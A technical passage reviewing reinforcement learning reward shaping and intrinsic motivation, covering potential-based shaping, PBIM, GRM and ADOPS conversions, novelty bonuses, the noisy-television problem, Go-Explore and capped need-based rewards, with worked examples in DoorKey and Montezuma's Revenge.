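The intermediate state does have a high value, because the goal is one step away. The designer's mistake was to pay the agent for that value as if it were a reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. If *r* is the true reward, *r̂* the altered one and *V*<sub>\*</sub> the value of each state, they define the degree of conflation β by

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

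Because there is no discounting, *V*<sub>\*</sub>(*s*) is how much more reward than the long-run average an optimal agent can expect to collect starting from *s*. The constants *c* > 0 and *k* only change the scale. When β = 0 the agent receives the true reward, and when β = 1 it is rewarded only for value.

Their theorem applies to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If *M* is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under *r̂* has a true average reward of −1. The proof shows that ε < β/3 and *M* > 9/β² are sufficient. For a β of 10%, this means ε below 1/30 and *M* above 900. These limits are conservative, since in the example with *M* = 20 and ε = 1/50, a β of just over 7% is enough.

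Raising the reward at the goal solved the problem in Zhai and colleagues' three-route maze, and it would work here too if the bonus at the intermediate state stayed fixed. With a goal reward of *M* = 1,000 and a bonus of 1, the agent moves on. But if the bonus is a fraction of the state's value, it grows with *M*, and the agent stays trapped.

Marklund and colleagues think two properties make an environment prone to this failure. First, some states offer a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, some states that the agent can visit often have a high value, but their own reward is well below average. They proved the theorem only for the three-state example and left a more general version for future work. Still, DoorKey has a similar structure, because reaching the goal ends the episode, while the agent can pick up the key any number of times.

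Their clearest example from a real system is a 2018 experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to the key and stayed at the top. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could collect the final reward only once, but it could stay on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues explain how a learned reward can come to favor such places. When people compare two short clips of behavior, they tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, and a common learning method treats that preference as evidence that the clip itself earned more reward. In the extreme case, people compare single steps from the same state and consider the expected future. With unlimited data, the method then learns the value function itself, apart from a constant. An agent that scores its own subgoals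 by how promising they look could make the same error.

The risk of changing the goal is greatest when a single policy trains on the sum of the intrinsic reward and the task reward. In h-DQN, the manager learns from the task reward alone, so a reward for reaching the ladder does not change its objective of maximizing points.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known failures came from using added rewards that lack a particular form. To use that form, the designer gives each state a score Φ(*s*), called its potential. For a step from *s* to *s′*, the agent then receives an added reward of

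$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a reward, and moving back incurs a charge. To see why this leaves the best policies unchanged, add up the shaping rewards over *N* steps, discounting each one as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = [\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

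The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent's choices cannot affect Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), because the starting state is already fixed. If the other term, γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>N</sub>), is zero, every policy's return changes by exactly the same amount, and the policies keep their ranking. The same calculation works from any state *s* and for any first action *a*:

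$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

All the actions in a given state lose the same amount, so the action that was best before is still best.

The proof depends on the value of γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>N</sub>). In a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If episodes end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero, whichever state that is. Forbes and colleagues credit this rule to 2017 work by Marek Grześ. The original proof covered tasks that never end and tasks that end in a single absorbing state.

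Suppose an agent is one step from two exits and its current state has a potential of 0. The first exit has a task reward of 1 and a potential of 0, and the second has a task reward of 0.5 and a potential of 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the second exit gives a total of 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 1.39, compared with 1 for the first, so the agent takes the second exit even though its task reward is lower. If both exits have a potential of 0, the agent takes the first.

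The formula must also use the same γ as the agent, and the potential must not depend on the action the agent is about to take. Ng and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward may change the best policy. A different reward may still be harmless in a particular environment, like the reward for food pellets in Pac-Man. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

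### Picking up and dropping the key

In DoorKey, let Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 0.99. The table shows what happens when the agent picks up the key and drops it on the next step. The last column discounts the second step by 0.99.

| Added reward | On picking up | On dropping | Total for the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.5 per pick-up | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
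| Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.005 |
| γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) | 0.495 | −0.5 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, an agent that repeats this loop forever collects 0.5 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 25. Reaching the goal earns less than 1, so the agent has no reason to open the door. Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to repeat the loop, even if the agent waits before dropping the key. Each step with the key in hand reduces the reward by 0.005, which exactly offsets the benefit of delaying the penalty for dropping it.

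Leaving out the γ gives the agent an extra 0.005 for every step it holds the key. The loop includes one such step. Holding the key forever would be worth 0.005 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.5, which is still less than finishing the task. If the potential were 2 instead of 0.5, holding the key forever would be worth 2, and the agent would do best to keep the key and never go to the goal. MiRA, a system that trains a language model to browse the web, uses an undiscounted variant of this kind.

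The agent is usually still holding the key when it reaches the goal. Since the final state must have a potential of zero, the agent receives a shaping reward of −0.5 on the step that completes the task. This takes back what the agent gained when it picked up the key, rather than punishing it for success.

Self-generated subgoals add a complication, because the potential changes whenever the agent chooses a new subgoal. According to Forbes and colleagues, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential may change over time, provided that each term uses the potential in force at its own moment:

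$$F = \gamma \Phi(s', t+1) - \Phi(s, t)$$

Suppose the agent is holding the key and switches its subgoal from the key to the door. If the new subgoal gives this state a potential of 0, the agent should lose 0.5 at the switch. A program that calculated both terms with the new subgoal would omit this loss. The agent could then drop the key without losing any reward, make the key its subgoal again and pick it up for another 0.495. It could keep collecting reward by repeating this cycle, even though the formula would look correct at every step.

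### The same effect from different starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for standard Q-learning, shaping does nothing that a different set of starting values couldn't do. Take one agent that receives shaping rewards, and another that receives none but starts with Φ(*s*) added to its estimate for every action in state *s*. Suppose both have the same experiences. The first agent's error on a step is

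$$\delta = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

The second agent's estimates are *Q* + Φ, so its error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \left[ Q(s', a') + \Phi(s') \right] - \left[ Q(s, a) + \Phi(s) \right]$$

Because Φ(*s′*) is the same for every action in *s′*, it can come out of the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both agents therefore make identical updates from then on. Their estimates always differ by Φ(*s*), but this doesn't affect how the actions in a state compare. Under the usual rules for choosing actions, including the greedy rule and the common ways of adding random exploration, the agents behave identically.

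The proof assumes a fixed potential and covers agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action. Wiewiora recommends that such agents start with better estimates instead of using shaping rewards. Starting estimates are harder to choose directly with a neural network or continuous states, so shaping may still be useful in those cases.

The equivalence shows that a potential is a first guess at the value of each state. The ideal guess is the optimal value. Forbes and colleagues note that Ng's team suggested using it when it is known, and found that this sped up learning in a grid world. With Φ equal to the optimal value, the best action in any state gives a combined reward of zero on average and every other action gives less, so the agent can tell good actions from bad ones by looking one step ahead. However, a designer who knew the optimal value of every state would already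 have solved the task. Ng and colleagues also give ways to construct approximate potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals.

A subgoal potential like the one for the key is a cruder guess. It immediately helps the agent learn to pick up the key. With a step size of 0.1, the first pick-up raises the estimate for that action by about 0.05, whereas the task reward alone would leave it at zero until after the agent had reached the goal. However, the potential is the same everywhere once the agent has the key, so it doesn't guide the agent toward the door.

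A bad guess at the potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can take a long time to correct. Suppose the designer gives a potential of 0.5 to holding a ball that has no use. This is equivalent to starting the agent with an estimate of 0.5 for every action it can take while holding the ball. If the agent never finds a reward, each update to an action other than dropping the ball lowers that action's estimate by a fraction α(1 − γ), or a thousandth when α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. If all these estimates fall together, each needs about 700 updates to halve. In the meantime, the agent has a reason to keep carrying the ball.

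The overall level of the potential matters too. For the bicycle, a natural choice of Φ is minus the distance from the goal in meters. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays 20 meters away then receives 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2 on every step. A later penalty would cancel this reward, but an untrained agent cannot anticipate it, so staying put looks better than it should. Setting Φ to 100 minus the distance, while keeping it at zero in final states, changes the reward for staying to −0.8 per step.

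This difference can greatly affect how long the agent takes to find the goal. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks with predictable moves. If the starting estimates are higher than the true values, actions the agent has tried tend to look worse than untried ones, so it explores systematically. Its search time then grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and actions. Starting estimates that are too low can make it grow exponentially. Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers what the best policy is, not how soon the agent will find it. Limiting the total intrinsic reward does not ensure that training succeeds either, and some of Metoyer's agents failed with bounded rewards.

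### Converting any intrinsic reward

A potential that depends only on the state cannot represent most novelty bonuses, because these also depend on where the agent has been. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to convert any intrinsic reward into a form that preserves the original goal. Forbes and colleagues describe a conversion published in 2015 that others later proved unsafe, because it protected the first action in an episode but not necessarily later ones.

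Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a simple conversion called PBIM. The agent receives its intrinsic rewards *F*<sub>n</sub> as usual until the last step of the episode, when it has to pay them all back:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

The powers of γ make the final penalty large enough to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, an intrinsic reward of 0.1 on the first step of a 100-step episode leads to a penalty of 0.27 on the last step. Discounted back to the start, that penalty is exactly 0.1, so the discounted intrinsic rewards sum to zero whatever the agent did. The agent still receives intrinsic rewards during the episode. The proof requires that an intrinsic reward doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later. This holds for most novelty bonuses but not for empowerment, which rewards an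 agent for being in states where its future actions can have many different effects.

The large penalty at the end can teach an agent that the later parts of a task are bad, even though the goal is usually there. A normalized version reduces this problem by subtracting the average intrinsic reward at each step, so that rewards and penalties both average about zero.

In their follow-up paper, Forbes and colleagues generalized the method so that it cancels each intrinsic reward after a chosen number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. They call this Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). It preserves the best policies if it cancels every reward exactly once and never before the agent receives it. A delay of zero cancels each reward immediately, while a very long delay gives PBIM.

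They tested both methods in DoorKey with PPO, using an intrinsic reward of *b*/*n* for the agent's *n*th visit to a position within an episode. Positions with and without the key counted separately. This reward can encourage the agent to waste time. With *b* = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent that waits for one step on a new tile earns 0.0125, but delaying a goal reward of 1 by one step reduces its value by only 0.005. With *b* = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the same wait earns 0.0025 and the reduction is 0.01, so the agent no longer gains by waiting.

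The table gives the average episode length at the end of training and, in parentheses, the number of training steps the agent needed to reach that level. All the converted rewards are normalized, and each agent trained for ten million steps.

| Intrinsic reward | *b* = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | *b* = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95 million) | Did not learn |
| Unconverted | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 62.0 (6.07 million) |
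| Repaid at the end (PBIM) | 36.4 (1.67 million) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |
| Repaid after 10 steps (GRM) | 36.8 (1.85 million) | 38.0 (1.19 million) |
| Repaid after 1 step (GRM) | 36.9 (8.71 million) | 37.5 (1.67 million) |

With the smaller reward, the final policies were nearly the same, and all but one of the intrinsic rewards in the table sped up learning. With the larger reward, the agent without a conversion took 62 steps per episode, which fits the prediction that it would waste time, while agents with GRM took about 38. PBIM has the same theoretical guarantee as GRM, but its agent still took 51 steps after training. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the long delay before the charge can mislead the agent so much that it is slow to settle on the best policy.

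Normalization was often essential as well. With γ = 0.995, PBIM without it never learned the task at either of the two reward sizes tested. The results are less certain than the table suggests, because the reported spread is across 16 parallel processes, apparently within a single run for each condition. The statistical tests can show that two trained policies differ, but not that another run would give the same result.

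Forbes and colleagues also tried a task where novelty did not help. An agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. Ordinary Q-learning found the best route in about 500 episodes, while an agent with the RND novelty bonus took around 4,000 to reach similar rewards. Agents using the normalized conversions learned about as fast as the agent with no bonus. In a version with a 50-column grid, the first paper reported that an agent using PBIM earned more than one without an intrinsic reward, though neither learned a stable route. In the follow-up, the agent without an intrinsic reward did as well as the best of the others, so the longer cliff is weak evidence that the conversions speed up learning.

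### Action-dependent shaping

These conversions work poorly in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, an intrinsic reward of 0.1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode makes PBIM subtract about 2,300 at the end. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PBIM with RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent never earned any task reward. GRM worked best when it subtracted each reward one step after giving it, but it still did significantly worse than ordinary RND.

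They also tried a method called PIES, which gradually reduces the intrinsic reward to zero, in this case by the midpoint of training. From then on, the agent has only the task reward, so the best policy is unchanged. The agent did well at first, but the intrinsic reward was still helping when PIES removed it, so performance fell sharply as the midpoint approached and never recovered.

Their alternative, ADOPS, does not require the intrinsic rewards to cancel out. It changes an intrinsic reward only if that reward would alter which actions are best for the task. The agent keeps separate estimates of the task return and the intrinsic return. Let *V*<sub>E</sub> and *V*<sub>I</sub> be their values in the current state under the current policy, and let *Q*<sub>E</sub> be the task return after a particular action. If the action is worse than the policy's average for the task (*Q*<sub>E</sub> <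 *V*<sub>E</sub>), ADOPS adds

$$F_2 = \min\left(0,\; V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F - \epsilon\right)$$

where *F* is the original intrinsic reward and ϵ is a tiny positive number. If the action is at least as good as average, the formula uses a maximum instead of a minimum and leaves out ϵ.

For example, suppose *V*<sub>E</sub> is 1 and *V*<sub>I</sub> is 0.5, for a total of 1.5. An action has a task return of only 0.9 but an intrinsic return, *F* + γ*V*<sub>I</sub>(*s′*), of 0.8. The total of 1.7 makes the action look better than average, so ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.2. If the intrinsic return were 0.55, the total would be 1.45, and ADOPS would leave the reward alone. The agent can earn more intrinsic reward for some actions than for others, as long as this doesn't make a bad action look good or a good one look bad.

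The proof does not require episodes to end, and it allows intrinsic rewards that depend on later actions. But it assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy when a different action in some state would be clearly better. The first assumption is a serious limitation early in a sparse-reward task, when the agent has little or no experience of the task reward. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a version called ADOPES, which starts with the unconverted intrinsic reward and phases in the correction as the estimates improve.

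Over 20 runs per method, all three tested versions of ADOPS averaged a higher final score than RND, and all clearly outperformed PIES. Only ADOPES was significantly better than RND (*p* = 0.038). This is modest evidence, especially since it comes from a single game and several versions were tested. The size of the intrinsic reward may also explain part of the difference. Halving the initial weight on the intrinsic reward made ADOPES learn faster, and the ADOPS paper suggests that PIES did well early on because its weight was falling toward a better value. The paper does not report a run of ordinary RND with the lower weight, so better tuning might close some of the gap without converting the reward.

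## Novelty rewards and the noisy television

Potential-based conversions keep a novelty bonus from changing which policy is best, but they don't steer the agent toward useful places. Many agents also use novelty to choose subgoals, so if the measure of novelty favors something useless, the subgoals will probably be useless too. Bagaria and colleagues' agent builds its subgoals from unusually novel scenes. *A Novel Approach to Curiosity and Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Interpretable Sub-Goals* (van Rossum, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021) adds a curiosity reward to the task reward for the network that proposes subgoals.

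### Counts, prediction errors and random networks

The simplest measure is a count. If the agent has visited state *s* a total of *n*(*s*) times, a common bonus is

$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This works in a small grid, but in a video game almost every screen differs from earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so nearly every count would be 1. Pseudo-counts get around this with a model that assigns each screen a probability ρ based on the screens so far. Let ρ′ be the probability after the model has trained on the same screen once more. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, give the pseudo-count as

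$$\hat{N}(s) = \frac{\rho(s)\,(1 - \rho'(s))}{\rho'(s) - \rho(s)}$$

If training on a screen raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2, as if the agent had seen that screen twice in 100 steps. A screen that resembles familiar ones can have a high pseudo-count even on its first appearance.

Another approach rewards the agent for being surprised. A network *f* predicts the next observation from the current state and action, and the bonus is its error:

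$$r^{\text{int}} = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert_2^2$$

The network trains on what the agent sees, so the error shrinks in familiar places. The function φ turns an observation into a shorter list of features. Without it, the network would have to predict every pixel. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of moving leaves, which would keep such an agent curious forever. Its method, ICM, learns φ by training a network to infer which action the agent took from the states before and after it. The leaves don't help identify the action, so the features tend to omit them.

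Random network distillation (RND) makes no prediction about the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a network *f* that has random weights and never changes. A second network learns to copy its output on the states the agent visits, and the bonus is the copying error:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert_2^2$$

The output of *f* serves only as a target for the second network to copy in each state, and the copy is poor for states unlike those the network has trained on. To test this, Burda and colleagues trained the second network mostly on images of handwritten zeros, plus a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of that digit it had trained on, the lower its error on new ones.

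### A television in a maze

Prediction error is a good measure of novelty only if it falls with experience. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the error can't fall. Their agent started in the room farthest from the goal in a nine-room 3D maze. It could move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. PPO agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

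Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel, so the agent could produce an unpredictable image at any time. The television drastically slowed learning, both with ICM's learned features and with features from a random network. With long enough training, however, agents sometimes still learned to collect the task reward consistently.

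ICM's features are meant to exclude anything the agent can't affect, but here the agent held the remote control. A sudden change of image is strong evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training a network to infer actions encourages it to encode what is on the screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness and traces the wider problem back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's early curiosity methods in 1991.

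Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not seen the problem in their game experiments. They found it soon afterward in Montezuma's Revenge, when they compared RND with a prediction-error bonus. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorizing a sequence of moves. The agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it could never predict whether one more step would take it through, so the next screen was always a surprise. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for PPO with no bonus.

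### Surprise that practice cannot remove

Suppose a pixel turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. An unfamiliar room may start with a larger error, but that error falls toward zero as the agent learns what the room looks like. An agent that maximizes prediction error will eventually prefer the pixel.

More experience can remove *epistemic* uncertainty but not *aleatoric* uncertainty. A useful bonus should respond only to the epistemic kind. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the bonus should fade to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings work.

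One way to separate the two is to reward the drop in error instead of the error, much as CURIOUS rewards changes in success rate. The random pixel then yields no reward on average, because its error stays at 0.25. This idea also dates from 1991, but the 2017 paper on ICM described it as computationally infeasible at the time. Another way is to estimate how much error comes from randomness and subtract it. For the pixel, subtracting an accurate estimate of 0.25 would cancel the whole bonus.

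RND avoids part of the problem because its target is a fixed function of what the agent sees, so the predictor could in principle learn to match it exactly. The agent would soon earn little novelty reward from a television with a few preset channels, even if they appeared in random order. But as *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out, a television that kept showing new images could keep the agent watching forever.

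*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests this problem on a 30×30 grid. Half of the grid gives predictable observations, while each visit to a cell in the other half produces 200 random zeros and ones. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible random patterns, so the agent almost never sees the same one twice. An agent that explores well should learn to predict the predictable half. After 35,000 steps, the average prediction error in that half over five seeds was 2.22 when RND measured the novelty of the agent's state and 6.84 when it measured the novelty of the observation. Giving RND the state solves the problem, but someone has to know which part of the input to leave out.

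Counting has the same weakness if the agent counts observations. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent that can either inspect an alarm or keep a changing display active. Observations have four possible labels, and the bonus is 1/√*n* for the *n*th sighting of a label. If the agent sees *m* labels equally often over *T* steps, its total bonus is roughly

$$m \cdot 2\sqrt{T/m} = 2\sqrt{mT}$$

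Over 10,000 steps, an agent that sees a single label earns about 200, and one that cycles through all four earns about 400. Inspecting the alarm produces at most two observations other than the default label, so over a long enough period the agent earns more by watching the more varied display, even though it learns less about the world that way.

### Detachment and derailment

A bonus that measures novelty perfectly can still fail. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, describe two ways this can happen.

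They call one of them detachment. Suppose an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, using up the novelty reward along the way. A few random moves then take it into the east maze, which is all new, and it explores that one completely. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers plenty of reward, but the path there no longer offers enough to lead the agent back. By this time the agent's network may also have forgotten the route.

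The other, derailment, happens when the agent would benefit from returning to a promising place but can't get there. Most agents explore by mixing random actions into their learned behavior throughout the episode. If a distant room takes 100 precise moves to reach and each move has a 5% chance of being replaced by a fatal one, the agent arrives on about one attempt in 170. At a 1% rate, it would arrive 37% of the time but explore little once there.

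Both problems apply to subgoals. A proposer that favors novelty may stop suggesting a doorway once it is familiar, even if it leads to an unexplored area. A worker that keeps exploring on the way to a distant subgoal may rarely reach it.

### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached, along with the best route it has found to each. To keep the archive manageable, it groups similar states into cells. In the first Atari experiments, it shrank each screen to a gray 11×8 image with a few levels of brightness, and screens that shrank to the same image belonged to the same cell.

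The agent repeatedly picks a cell from the archive, returns to it without exploring, and then explores from there. It adds any new cells it finds and replaces a stored route when it finds a better one. The archive prevents detachment because it keeps the cells at the edge of the west maze however long the agent spends in the east. Returning before exploring prevents derailment because the agent starts taking random actions only after it arrives.

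The easiest way to return is to load a saved copy of the simulator. This produces a fixed list of actions that may fail if anything changes, so a second phase uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with randomness. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same testing rules. The method averaged 6,954 points on Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored none.

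Go-Explore had an advantage in these comparisons, since the earlier agents had to play their way back from the start each time. It had the same advantage in a test where a simulated robot arm had to place an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves. An agent with a count bonus based on the same cells found no task reward after a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. That agent earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment.

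A later version trains a goal-conditioned policy to follow the stored route from cell to cell instead of loading saved states, so each cell serves as a self-generated subgoal. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, although its cells used information chosen by people, such as the explorer's position, the room and the keys in hand.

That version also provides direct evidence about subgoals. Each time the agent returned to a cell, it chose at random whether to explore with random actions or with its policy, which pursued other cells as goals. In both games, pursuing goals ultimately led to more than four times as many new cells as taking random actions. Both methods started from similar situations within the same runs, so differences in tuning or training time can't explain the gap.

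### Bonuses tuned on one game

Many teams tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether those bonuses help in other games. They added RND, ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count to the same learning algorithm, an improved DQN called Rainbow, and kept its other settings fixed. The control had no bonus and used ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action some of the time. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, with five runs per method on the games they examined most closely.

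On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than the control, while ICM gained much less. On six other games with sparse rewards, the bonuses made no visible difference overall, though the control clearly outscored them on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by about as much on others. The table gives scores after 50 million frames for games chosen to show this range. The first four have sparse rewards.

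| Game | No bonus | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,443 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 |
| Battle Zone | 30,960 | 31,272 | 16,167 | 32,358 |

Tuning on a single game was an obvious possible explanation, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and one of the pseudo-counts on five other games. Scores rose on those games, but the overall pattern of results didn't change. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help on the sparse-reward games, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

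The comparison doesn't show that novelty is useless. Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often, which may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. RND was also at a disadvantage. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges leaving out other techniques from the RND paper that were critical to its results. Still, the study is good evidence that success on one hard game is a poor predictor of success on another, and that a stronger learning algorithm can account for gains that researchers credit to a bonus.

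### How much the bonus should count

A bonus can also distract an agent that already knows how to earn the task reward. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often started taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest these situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent had rarely seen them.

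Van Rossum and colleagues found that intrinsic rewards also reduced performance on a small DoorKey grid. On the 8×8 grid, an agent with no intrinsic reward averaged 0.94, compared with 0.87 to 0.89 for RND, AMIGo and their own subgoal agent. If every agent finished every episode, those with intrinsic rewards took about twice as many steps. On a 10×10 grid, intrinsic rewards were essential. The agent without one scored 0, while RND and AMIGo scored just over 0.8 and the subgoal agent scored 0.92.

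The usual remedy is to tune the bonus's weight, β, but the best value varies widely. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that one pseudo-count worked best with β = 0.0005 on Montezuma's Revenge and 0.0001 on their second set of games, while the other worked best with 0.1. Burda and colleagues make the choice easier by dividing the RND bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns vary, which keeps the bonus on a similar scale across games.

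They also estimate future bonuses and future task reward separately. The estimate of task reward stops at "game over", while the estimate of bonuses continues into the next game, so the agent doesn't lose all future bonuses if a risky jump into an unknown room ends the game. If the estimate of task reward also continued, the agent could exploit this by collecting an easy reward near the start, ending the game on purpose and repeating.

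Reducing β on a fixed schedule is risky, as PIES showed when it removed the bonus while the agent still needed it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, instead balance the two rewards with what they call an extrinsic-intrinsic optimality constraint. The idea is to maximize the combined return only among policies that do as well as possible on the task. A standard way to enforce such a constraint is to maximize

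$$(1 + \alpha)\, J^{\text{task}} + J^{\text{int}}$$

where *J* is the expected return from each reward. The multiplier α grows whenever the agent falls short on the task, so the bonus loses influence. If no policy has earned any task reward yet, none falls short, and the bonus keeps its full weight. The best possible task return is unknown during training, so the algorithm needs a stand-in, such as a second policy trained on the task reward alone.

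An automatic rule of this kind can go wrong when the task reward is misleading. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. Burda and colleagues found that the RND bonus was too small to make this worthwhile, and their agent did it only rarely, by accident. Lowering the bonus's weight to protect the task reward would have made this even rarer.

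In some tasks, the policies that are best for the task are also best for the sum of the task return and the weighted bonus, whatever the weight. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for a simplified task in which an agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence. Each additional correct answer increases the task return and never reduces the bonus. The proof covers dense rewards, and sparse ones if the discount factor is high enough. Like the guarantee for potential-based shaping, it doesn't cover how fast the agent learns.

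## An agent that can satisfy its own reward signal

The noisy television gave an agent an endless source of surprise that it could trigger at will. One possible safeguard is to cap the intrinsic reward an agent can collect in an episode, so that exploiting this reward earns little. Metoyer tested this with a reward modeled on drives such as hunger, where needs build up and the agent earns reward for relieving them. The cap removed the incentive to abandon the task, but nearly all agents failed to learn the task when they could also relieve their needs directly.

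### Three needs and a cap of 0.75

The agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp an object and to open a door. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by *g* on each step. In DoorKey, picking up an object or changing the state of the door lowers the matching need by 1, to zero or very close to it. A view the agent has not yet had in the episode lowers the explore need by 0.1. The intrinsic reward is the drop in *D*, the sum of the squared needs:

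$$r_t^{\text{int}} = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2$$

If the needs don't grow, the first pick-up earns 0.5² = 0.25, the first change to the door also earns 0.25, and the first new view earns 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09. If the needs grow, each step that satisfies none of them gives the agent a small negative reward. The agent observes its needs and trains on the sum of this reward and the task reward.

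Over an episode of *T* steps, all the values of *D* between the first and the last cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}) \right] = D(h_0) - D(h_T) \leq 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

*D* is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so no policy can collect more than 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise the limit:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t^{\text{int}} = D(h_0) - (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} D(h_t) - \gamma^{T-1} D(h_T) \leq 0.75$$

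Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward leaves out γ and doesn't set the final potential to zero, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

An episode that never reaches the goal earns no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75. A 17-step solution earns a task reward of 0.976, which is worth about 0.83 at the start of the episode with γ = 0.99. Solving therefore gives a higher return unless the growing needs reduce the agent's return by more than 0.08 on the way. They usually add to it, because the agent has to pick up the key and open the door anyway.

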